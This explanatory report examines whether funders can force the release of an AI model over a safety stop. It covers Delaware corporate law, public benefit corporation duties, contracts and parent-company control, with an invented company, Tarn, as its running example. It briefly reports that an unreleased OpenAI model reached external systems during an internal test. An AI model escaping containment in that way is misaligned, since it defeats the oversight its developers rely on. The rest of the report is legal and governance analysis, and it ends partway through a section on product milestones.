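# Whether investors can force an AI release that safety reviewers have not approved

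## How AI companies are funded, and what it would mean to force a release

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google and xAI compete with them. Building and running these models is very expensive, and the companies raise much of the money from outsiders who expect something in return. Some of the companies have also given a person or committee the authority to hold a model back on safety grounds. A *safety stop* is an authorized decision to delay, limit or cancel a model's release because of safety concerns. An *unapproved release* is a release made before the required safety review is complete or against its result.

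A company's funding arrangements can conflict with its safety review. A finished model that has not been approved for release earns nothing, while the company must still pay for chips, electricity and staff. Whether funders can force the model's release depends on the rights they hold, which vary widely.

### Who supplies the money

A *funder* is anyone whose money the developer depends on. Shareholders are the most familiar kind. Venture capital firms buy shares while a company is private, and the public can buy them once it lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did on 19 November 2026. Many savers hold such shares indirectly. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* names five investment trusts that owned a stake in Anthropic before the listing. The stake made up 7.5% of the assets of one of them, Baillie Gifford US Growth.

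A shareholder gets a claim on future profits, the chance to sell at a higher price, and usually a vote on who sits on the board. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, each Class A share carries one vote, while Class N shares carry the same financial rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. The holders of these *non-voting shares* are mainly Anthropic's strategic business partners, so a funder can own a large part of the company without having a say in electing its directors.

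Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also *public benefit corporations* (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Investors in a PBC know from the start that its directors may lawfully weigh other things against returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned that this could lead some investors to discount the stock.

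Cloud and chip suppliers are among the biggest investors in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, alongside $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft. Google's total includes $30 billion that depends on *milestones*, events such as a launch or a revenue level that trigger a payment or a right. Investors often divide a promised sum into instalments, or *tranches*, and attach a condition to each.

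A supplier gains twice from such a deal, because the developer spends much of its money on the supplier's chips and data centres. The developer often does this through a *compute commitment*, a long-term promise to pay for computing capacity, usually whether or not it releases a model. The investment firm InterCapital counted about $145 billion of these commitments in three Anthropic agreements, with more than $100 billion owed to Amazon over ten years. Either side can leave one of the three agreements at 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay less than the total.

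Lenders receive interest and get their money back on a fixed date. They protect themselves with *covenants*, which are promises that give the lender a remedy if the borrower breaks them. For example, a borrower might promise to keep a minimum amount of cash and have to repay the loan at once if it falls short. Some funders are both lenders and shareholders. Fortune reported that Amazon holds preferred stock in Anthropic, whose holders are typically paid before ordinary shareholders, and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

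A parent company owns the developer, takes its profits and losses, and chooses its managers. SpaceX is the parent company of xAI. Google develops its models in-house, so the executives who fund the work and those who launch the product answer to the same board.

Donors give to a non-profit and receive no shares. They can usually obtain at most a promise about how the non-profit will use the gift. OpenAI is still headed by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). That makes the foundation a *mission guardian*, a body that can put a company's stated purpose ahead of its investors' wishes, although the foundation's own wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

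### From test results to launch

OpenAI has published a detailed account of who decides on a release. Staff first test a model for abilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches "High" capability in biology, chemistry or computer security needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Outsiders now take part in the testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot with assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

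The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI managers. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, but it cannot halt a release. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to release and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, since OpenAI expressly denied the group the ability to "filibuster". The chief executive's office appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members to one-year terms. The board can reverse the release decision. The *Safety and Security Committee* (SSC), which now belongs to the foundation's board, can require safety measures up to halting a release.

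A safety stop can occur at several points along this chain, the earliest well before there is a product to launch. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause followed an internal test in which an unreleased model had reached external systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for computer security. It was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework at the time, so the division of powers in the 2025 version may change.

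A company can let its own staff use a model while keeping it from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI's chief executive can stop a model at the external deployment step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

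A bad test result or a warning from the advisory group does not amount to a safety stop, because neither the testers nor the group have authority over the launch. If OpenAI's chief executive released a model against the group's advice, the release would be unapproved but would still follow the decision procedure in the Preparedness Framework. Under OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it records why it considers the risk acceptable. This constrains such a release somewhat, but the details of who decides are still in the Preparedness Framework, which leaves the decision to the chief executive.

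Less is publicly known about who approves releases at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board. Earlier versions of the company's safety policy left deployment questions to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

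Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and dropped what many readers had taken as a promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explained that the board and Anthropic's trust must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. They suggested that Anthropic require board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability, which the new policy does not require. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, whether or not the policy requires it.

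At both companies, then, much depends on the chief executive. A funder who persuades the chief executive may not need the power to override anyone, unless a higher body intervenes.

### Five routes to an unapproved release

To give a *direct order with legal force*, an investor needs a right, from its shares or a contract, that obliges the company to launch. A court can enforce such a right by ordering *specific performance*, which requires the company to do what the contract promised rather than pay damages.

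A *financial penalty for delay* leaves the company free to wait, but waiting costs it money under an agreement it has already signed. For example, an investor can withhold an installment of funding, or a lender can treat a missed launch as a breach of the loan's terms. Compute commitments work less directly, because the developer owes the same amount whether or not it delays, but a delay deprives it of the sales revenue it was going to use to pay.

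*Replacing the people who decide* changes who applies the rules but not the rules themselves. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within four days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so the episode is evidence of how quickly decision-makers can be replaced, but not an example of a forced release.

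*Informal pressure* is anything a funder can do without a special right, such as making phone calls, complaining in the press, hinting about the next funding round or selling shares. It does not have to push towards release. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

A *release by a partner that already holds a copy* requires no action from the developer. A cloud company may have a licence to sell access to the model and a copy of its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, on its own machines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, detailed logging and a requirement that several people approve access among its protections for unreleased weights. A cloud company that stores the encrypted weights without the key cannot release the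 model.

For each route, one kind of evidence would show that a funder could take it, and another that a funder did.

| Route | Evidence that the route is open | Evidence that a funder took it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct order | A contract clause, charter provision or voting right that covers the launch itself | A formal demand or court order, and then the launch |
| Financial penalty | An agreement in which a payment or a loan's terms depend on a launch or its date | Board papers or testimony in which the deciders weigh the sum against the review |
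| Replacement | Enough votes, or a right of appointment, to remove whoever holds the stop | A removal while the stop is in force, and a reversal by the successors |
| Informal pressure | Access to the deciders, or money the company will soon need | Messages or sworn accounts that connect a funder's words with the change of mind |
| Partner's copy | A licence that reaches unreleased models, and possession of usable weights | The model on sale from the partner while the developer's stop still stands |

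Listed companies have to publish some of the documents in the middle column. Those in the last column usually become public only through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries. An early launch alone is weak evidence of investor pressure, because companies also shorten reviews to beat a rival. If a company released a model one week before a funding deadline, outsiders couldn't tell from the timing whether it had rushed to meet the deadline or to beat a competitor.

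### Compulsion and pressure

A funder *compels* a release when it can lawfully bring one about even if the people who imposed the safety stop keep refusing. A funder *presses* for a release when those people can lawfully keep refusing and the funder can change only the consequences of refusing. The distinction depends on the funder's power rather than on whether the model is eventually released, because pressure can succeed and a funder may never use its power to compel.

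Tarn, an invented company, has a charter that gives a three-member safety committee the power to halt any release. Tarn plans to launch a new model on 1 April, but testers find that it gives beginners effective help in attacking the controls of water-treatment plants. On 1 March the committee halts the launch until engineers repair the safeguards, which they expect to do by 1 September. Calder, an investment fund, owns 30% of Tarn's shares and the votes attached to them, and wants the model on sale in April.

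If Calder has shares but no other rights, it can vote against directors at the next meeting, complain, or sell, but it cannot force the model's release. Its votes concern only who sits on the board, and the holders of the other 70% can outvote it.

Now suppose that when Calder invested, it got Tarn to promise in writing to put the model on sale by 30 June, with no exception for safety and with a right to specific performance. In July a judge orders the launch. The committee can no longer lawfully hold the model back, and directors who defied the judge would risk punishment for contempt of court. Calder has compelled the release through its contract rather than its 30% stake, since a customer with the same clause and no shares could have obtained the same order. If the judge had refused the order and awarded $400 million in damages instead, Tarn could have paid and kept the model back, so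 Calder could only have pressured Tarn to release it.

In another version, Calder has no such clause but has promised Tarn a further $2 billion if the model launches by 30 June. Tarn also owes $150 million a month for computing. If Tarn waits until September, it loses the $2 billion and the sales it would have made in the meantime. The $750 million computing bill for those five months is not a cost of the delay, because Tarn would owe it anyway. All of this puts pressure on Tarn but does not force a release, because the committee can still say no.

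The distinction between a financial penalty and a court order is worth keeping even if Tarn has cash for only four months. A committee that expects its refusal to bankrupt the company has little freedom to refuse, but Tarn can answer a penalty with reserves, a new investor or a renegotiated date, none of which would satisfy a court order. The classification changes if a default entitles a lender to seize Tarn's shares or the model itself, because the lender then gains either power over the people who decide or its own copy of the model.

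The votes attached to Calder's 30% matter only in the replacement variant. Calder finds allies with another 21%, and together they vote out Tarn's directors. Tarn's charter lets the board appoint the safety committee, so the new board dismisses the committee's three members and chooses three others, who lift the halt in May. This is compulsion, but only the 51% together had the power to compel. The new committee members might read the same test results and keep the halt in place, and the coalition would then have to replace them too, so this power is slower and less certain than a court order. It would fail altogether if an independent body chose the committee and shareholders could not remove that body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, is an attempt at this kind of protection.

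Suppose instead that Calder has no allies. Its manager calls Tarn's chief executive every week, tells a newspaper that the company is falling behind, and hints that Calder may sit out the next funding round. Tarn's shares fall 12%. In May the committee reopens its review, accepts a lighter test and lifts the halt. This is still pressure rather than force, because the committee could have refused again, as it had in March. The hint about the next round also differs from the $2 billion tranche, which Calder had promised on a condition, since Calder owed Tarn nothing in a future round. An investigator would have trouble showing that the pressure changed the decision. The committee may have had an honest reason to think the lighter test was sufficient, and its minutes would probably give that reason.

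Finally, suppose Calder is a cloud company that hosts Tarn's models and has a licence to sell access to each of them from the day training ends. It has the model's weights in usable form, and on 15 April it starts selling access through its own service, over the committee's objection. This meets the definition of compulsion even though nobody has ordered Tarn to do anything, because the model has been lawfully released while the committee still refuses to approve it. If the licence instead covered only models that Tarn had already released, Calder would be in breach of contract and a court could order it to withdraw the service. But if Calder had let customers download the weights, the order would not recover their copies.

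## Whether shareholders or a parent company can order a release

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their shareholders can make them do. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the board in charge of a corporation's business and affairs, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation it files with the state when it is founded) provides otherwise. Launching a product is a business decision, so the directors could lawfully decline even if holders of 90% of the shares called for an immediate launch.

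Shareholders cannot rewrite this rule on their own. They can vote on a charter amendment only after the board declares it advisable, according to *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (Laster, 2026), a decision of Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery. Shareholders can often adopt bylaws, a company's internal rules, without the board. But the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2008 that one bylaw proposed by shareholders would violate section 141(a), and a bylaw ordering a launch would probably fail for the same reason.

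Shareholders choose the directors, and a majority of the votes can generally remove any director or the whole board, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need cause to remove them unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause, which matters for Anthropic's trust.

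### Agreements that bind the board

A board can give away part of its power by contract. In a traditional shareholder agreement, shareholders agree among themselves how to vote. Hiatt (2025) describes a "new wave" of agreements between a shareholder and the company itself, which often let that shareholder keep control after its share of the votes has shrunk.

The investment bank Moelis & Company had such an agreement with its founder. It required the board to get his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget and appointing or removing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery wrote that with those rights in place "the Board is not really a board," and it struck them down because, taken together, they violated section 141(a).

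The Delaware General Assembly changed the rule within six months. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024. Under the current Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, a company may agree with a current or prospective shareholder to take specified actions, to refrain from them, or to get someone's consent before taking them. It may also promise that its board will take those actions. The board decides the minimum the company must receive in return.

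The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, nine years after the parties signed the agreement. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court did not decide whether the consent rights violated section 141(a). It held that they were at most *voidable* (in force until someone successfully challenges them) because the company could lawfully have put the same rights in its charter.

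A Delaware company can now make a contract with a shareholder that takes decisions away from the board, and section 141(a) alone no longer invalidates it. Agreements that were already in court by August 2024 are still open to challenge, but a challenge can come too late. A charter can restrict the board at least as much. Laster inferred from the Supreme Court's ruling that a charter may require a shareholder's approval for any list of board decisions, however detailed, and that no core of board power is protected. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) notes that he also expected the ruling's effect on other disputes about section 141(a) to be less predictable.

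Many of the rights in these cases are vetoes, which can stop a company from acting but can't make it act. At Goosehead, an insurance business, the founders' consent rights lasted as long as they held 10% of the shares, and originally covered the hiring and firing of the chief executive. An investor in an AI company with similar rights could refuse to approve a new chief executive or a share sale until the company launched a model. This would put pressure on the company, but it could still withhold the model.

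To compel a launch, a shareholder needs the company's promise to put a model on sale by a fixed date, like the one Tarn gave Calder in the example above. Section 122(18) permits such a promise, but a shareholder cannot enforce a term that contradicts the charter, and Tarn's charter gives a safety committee the power to halt any release.

The result would depend on how Tarn drafted that power. Under the statute, a contract can restrict an action that the charter authorizes directors to take without contradicting the charter. If the committee's members are directors and the charter only authorizes them to halt a release, Calder could argue that Tarn was free to promise they would not do so. Calder would have a much weaker case if the charter barred Tarn from releasing a model over the committee's objection. The legislature's official synopsis of the amendment confirms that a charter can also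 deny the company the power to make specified types of contract, which could include promises to launch.

Even a valid promise binds only the company. According to the synopsis, section 122(18) does not authorize penalties against directors personally. Directors also still owe the company and its shareholders *fiduciary duties* of loyalty and care when they decide whether to perform or break the contract. A board that concluded a launch would do serious harm could refuse, and the company would face the consequences under contract law. A court could limit even damages if the directors breached their duties by making the promise.

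These protections are weaker when the investor's right is in the charter, because Laster reasoned that a charter provision can narrow the directors' duties along with their powers. Companies can also use a charter provision to protect a safety stop, and OpenAI's charter contains a special duty on safety for this purpose.

Outsiders may not know that a promise to launch exists. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, points out that a private company's shareholder agreements are private, so control can change hands without even other investors knowing. A contract's title can also be misleading. *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder Agreement* (Ervine, 2026) describes a dispute between Masimo and its founder, Joe Kiani. His employment agreement promised him 2.7 million share units, about 5% of the company, plus $35 million if he lost the chair or control of the board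 changed. The court treated the contract as a governance agreement under section 122(18) and sent Masimo's claims of breached fiduciary duty to California, where the contract required such disputes to be heard. If an AI company had a similar agreement with an investor, a judge outside Delaware might decide whether its directors had acted properly.

Other shareholders may struggle to undo an investor's control once it has these rights. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery dismisses $700 million derivative suit* reports that in June 2026 the court dismissed a suit over how Alcon Research, an investor with consent rights and board seats to fill, had consolidated control of a biotechnology company.

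### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance profit, public benefit and the interests of those affected. The company names the public benefit in its charter. Axios quotes Anthropic's as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

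The statute does not rank or weight these interests. A director satisfies the duty by making a decision that is informed, free of personal conflict, and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who strikes the wrong balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware lets a charter shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

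This strongly protects a board that delays a release, and it protects a board that approves one almost as well, as long as the directors have informed themselves and weighed the danger. The directors decide how much revenue to give up for safety.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people whom a model might harm or benefit. Section 367 also requires the plaintiffs, alone or as a group, to own at least 2% of a private company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

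Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore greatly widened the group that can sue. At a valuation of $1 trillion, which Axios thought Anthropic might exceed, a 2% stake would cost $20 billion, whereas a $2 million stake is now enough. The threshold makes no exception for outstanding shares without votes, so a cloud company with non-voting shares could apparently sue. A pension fund that thought the board was taking too many risks could also sue. Either would face the same deferential test.

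### Whether delay breaches a duty to shareholders

A funder with no contractual right to a launch might still argue that directors who hold back a profitable model are breaking the law. The argument has four steps:

1. Directors must run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders.
2. Releasing the model now would earn the shareholders more than waiting.
3. Directors who knowingly choose the less profitable course breach their duty.
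4. A court can correct the breach by ordering the release.

The claim that directors must serve shareholders' financial interests has some legal support at an ordinary corporation. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery cancelled a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-ads company, because its directors had used it to protect a culture of public service rather than the value of the shares. Directors of an ordinary AI company would therefore be unwise to announce that they did not care about returns. But they can usually connect safety to the company's long-term interests, and the law sets no deadline for a decision to benefit the company. The claim is legally wrong at Anthropic or OpenAI, because the statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests.

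An immediate release might be forecast to earn more, but that forecast could easily be wrong. A dangerous model can bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause. Delaware judges avoid deciding which forecast was better. Under the *business judgment rule*, they presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes this as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Section 141(e) also protects a board by allowing directors to rely in good faith on reports from officers, board committees and carefully chosen experts. A board that delayed a launch on the advice of its safety staff would have a written record to support its decision.

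Directors also do not breach their duties by choosing a course they know will bring in less money this year. Companies do this whenever they spend on research or recall a faulty product. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder would need to show, for example, that a director was secretly helping a competitor or that the board imposed the delay without looking at the test results. That has become harder to show. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* describes *Ayers v. Foley*, a June 2026 ruling that applied a new presumption that directors are disinterested. Allegations about directors' pay, business relationships and overlapping board seats were not enough to rebut it. An investor who complained that an OpenAI director also sat on the foundation's board would need better evidence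 than that.

The final step, from a breach of duty to a court-ordered release, is the weakest. A court that finds a breach can award damages or set a transaction aside, but it has no expertise in deciding when software is ready. The best-known American case on shareholders' profits, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), shows courts' reluctance to make operating decisions. Michigan's Supreme Court ordered Henry Ford's company to pay a large dividend, but refused to stop him from spending money on a new plant. An investor who wants a model on sale is asking a court to make this sort of decision. Raising the argument in a letter to the board might put pressure on a director who has not taken legal advice, but it gives shareholders no realistic way to compel a release.

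### Liability for ignoring safety

Directors can also be sued for paying too little attention to safety. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The company recalled all its products and closed its factories for months, then needed a rescue financing that greatly reduced existing shareholders' stakes, as Mondaq recounts. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that inspections had found increasingly serious problems before the outbreak and that no record showed the board ever discussing them.

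In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case against Blue Bell's directors to proceed. The ruling came before any trial and did not find the directors liable. The court held that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring and reporting on issues that Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls mission-critical. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations. According to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), the court replied that this showed at most that managers were nominally complying, not that the board was overseeing safety.

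An AI company that tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons would have trouble denying that safety is mission-critical. Its board would be taking a legal risk if it let the tests be cancelled to meet an investor's deadline, or if it had no way of learning their results. PBC status might not protect directors who never heard about a danger, because section 365 protects only informed decisions.

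*Marchand* gives less protection when directors hear the warning and launch anyway. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) stresses that plaintiffs must prove bad faith, for example that directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags. A board that read the safety team's objection, ordered some extra safeguards and approved the launch could answer that it had considered the red flag and disagreed about how serious it was. The business judgment rule would then help the directors, provided the launch was lawful. The case is a better deterrent to skipping a safety review than to overruling one. It still gives directors a good argument against an impatient funder, because Blue Bell's neglect hurt its own shareholders.

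### When the funder owns the laboratory

All these protections depend on the company having several shareholders and on its directors owing duties to each of them. They mostly disappear when one parent company owns all the shares.

The leading Delaware case is *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* In 1986 Panhandle Eastern decided to turn its wholly owned subsidiary Anadarko into a separate company by distributing Anadarko's shares to Panhandle's shareholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's board voted 3–2 to rewrite contracts between the two companies in Panhandle's favour. All three directors in the majority held positions in Panhandle's group, and Anadarko's general counsel had warned them that the terms were unfair to the incoming shareholders. A new board cancelled the contracts and Anadarko sued. Walsh (1988), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, rejected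 the claim. He held that until the distribution, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary were obliged only to manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders.

Directors of a wholly owned AI laboratory therefore could not justify a safety stop by citing interests of the laboratory that differ from its owner's. They could tell the parent that the launch would damage the whole group, and they could refuse to break the law. If the parent still wanted the model released, it could replace them the same day. If Calder had owned all of Tarn, the safety committee's halt would have lasted only until Calder appointed a new board and amended the charter.

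Making the laboratory a public benefit corporation would add little protection. Its directors would have to balance profit against the public benefit, but under section 367 only a shareholder can enforce that duty, and the parent would be the only shareholder.

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. They considered one used by non-profit groups, because the founders thought that a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021. An agreement might have created a body with its own legal right to refuse Google. Instead, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023 and made the laboratory more central to Google's products.

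*Anadarko* does not apply to a British company, but English law gives a sole owner at least as much power. Shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote. The standard articles for private companies also let shareholders direct the board to take a specified action if 75% of the votes support it, which goes further than Delaware's default rule. A parent that owns every share of a company with these articles can therefore order its directors to act. Google may not need to give such an order, since it sells the Gemini models through its own products and cloud service.

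The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* require a safety case (a written argument that the risks are acceptable) for models that reach certain levels of dangerous capability. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version listed two councils within Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples of such bodies. These councils can stop a release on safety grounds, but they are part of the company they supervise, and Google's management can change their members or powers.

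Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, little more than a year after its founding. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. *Anadarko* is therefore only a guide to how a court might treat xAI's directors. But in practice, Musk can replace anyone at xAI who refuses to release a model, because he runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes.

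xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numerical limits for release, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model may answer. It also planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks. It did not identify a person or committee, independent of management, whose approval a release needed. An xAI employee who found that a model exceeded a limit could point to the company's own policy, but could not hold the model back if Musk disagreed.

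A parent company's power to order a release doesn't pass to everyone who invests in it. SpaceX's outside shareholders, for example, supply money to the group, but Musk can outvote them.

No parent company owns Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chair and chief executive, holds about 13% of the shares but roughly 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other investors cannot remove him or elect a board he opposes, so he can ignore their demands for a faster launch as long as he is willing to let the share price fall.

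This arrangement protects a safety stop only while Zuckerberg supports it. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company would not release a model that its senior leaders judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one they judged critical. If they halted a release that Zuckerberg wanted, he could overrule them as chief executive, and a board that supported them would risk removal. Minority shareholders have the most protection when a controlling shareholder takes something for himself at their expense. A launch would normally give Zuckerberg no such private benefit, because all shareholders would share the profit in proportion to their holdings.

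## Whether a contract can require a release, and when the law forbids it

A funder that cannot outvote the other shareholders can still negotiate a launch date into its contract. Suppose Tarn's agreement with its funder, Calder, contains the clause "the company shall make the model generally available by 30 June". Tarn's safety committee halts the launch on 1 March, and its engineers expect repairs to the safeguards to take until 1 September. On 1 July the model has still not been released, and Calder sues in Delaware.

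### What a court could do about a missed launch date

The judge would first have to decide whether Tarn had broken its promise. An invitation-only trial would not make the model generally available. A public version that refuses all questions about industrial control systems might do so, unless the contract defines "the model" too narrowly to include that version.

Tarn could not expect the judge to add a safety exception that the parties left out. Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026) describes Delaware's reputation as "contractarian", meaning its courts hold parties to the wording of their agreements. Every Delaware contract includes an *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*, which lets a judge fill gaps that the parties could not have anticipated. But AI companies have for years published policies on holding back dangerous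 models, so Tarn could hardly call a safety delay unforeseeable. It could have asked for a deadline extension clause, which suspends a deadline during a safety stop.

The ordinary remedy for a broken contract is *expectation damages*, a sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. In the earlier example, a judge awarded Calder $400 million. If Calder's only loss was a fall in the value of its 30% stake, it would have to show that the missed date lowered the whole company's value by about $1.3 billion. That is hard to show when the model goes on sale two months later and the shares may recover. The payment would also reduce the value of Calder's own shares by $120 million, so its net gain would be $280 million.

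A court can award damages for a broken contract even when the amount is uncertain. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an award of $113 million for lost profits on a smallpox drug that was still in development when the dispute began. The court accepted that a judge may demand less precise proof of the amount when the breach was wilful. Calder would argue that this applies to a safety stop, because the stop is deliberate.

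The parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing on a sum in advance. Delaware courts enforce such *liquidated damages* if the loss was hard to estimate at signing and the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. They refuse to enforce a *penalty*, a sum set so high that it is meant to frighten the other side into performing. A court would probably enforce a payment of $50 million for each month of delay if Calder could explain the figure. It probably would not enforce a payment of $5 billion for missing the date by a day, and Calder could then recover only the loss it proved. If the contract makes the agreed sum the only remedy, Tarn can withhold the model for as long as it is willing to pay.

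The rule against penalties applies to payments for breaking a promise, so it generally does not help Tarn if Calder agreed to pay a further tranche only after a launch and withholds it when there is no launch.

An investor who wants the launch itself needs specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. Under *Osborn v. Kemp* (2010), a Delaware Supreme Court decision about the sale of a house, the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it is entitled to the order and that damages would be inadequate. It must also be ready to carry out its own side of the contract. The judge then considers whether the order would cause more harm than it would prevent.

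Courts hesitate to order work that they would have to supervise. In 1968 the Court of Chancery refused to make a contractor hire 300 more workers for a night shift at a steel plant where construction had fallen behind. Britain's House of Lords explained the difficulty more fully in 1997, when it refused to make the owner of Safeway keep a loss-making supermarket open for the rest of its lease. The parties might have kept returning to court to argue about how the company was running the shop, with the threat of punishment for contempt each time. An order to run an AI service could lead to similar arguments, with Calder complaining that Tarn was charging too much, providing too little computing capacity or suspending too many users.

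Calder has a good answer to this, because it negotiated a right to specific performance and Delaware judges often enforce such rights. They commonly accept the parties' agreement that damages would be inadequate. In 2001 the Court of Chancery ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meatpacker IBP, and in 2021 it ordered a private equity firm's acquisition company to buy DecoPac, which supplies cake decorations. Those buyers only had to close a deal, and putting a finished model on sale is closer to that than to running a supermarket for years, since Tarn's staff might be able to open access in an afternoon. If the committee had halted the launch over a vague worry it could not document, a judge might well order Tarn to go ahead.

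Tarn's better defence is the danger to people outside the contract. Even if the two companies agree that damages are inadequate, a judge can still consider the risk to the public. A written test result showing that the model helps beginners attack water treatment plants would count heavily against a release order that brought Calder's revenue forward by two months. The judge would most likely refuse the order and award damages instead.

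Tarn might also have the model ready before a court rules. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the Court of Chancery treated the case as urgent and set the trial for October. On that timetable, Calder's suit would go to trial a month after the engineers expected to finish. To get a court order in July, as in the earlier example, Calder would have to sue in the spring, as soon as Tarn made clear it would miss the date.

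### How courts treat product milestones

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a company developing surgical robots, on 1 April 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Auris's shareholders could also receive up to $2.35 billion in *earnouts*, payments the buyer owes only if the business reaches agreed milestones. The earnouts depended on US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions about two robots, iPlatform and Monarch, according to Arnold & Porter's *Lessons from Johnson and Johnson v. Fortis* (2026).

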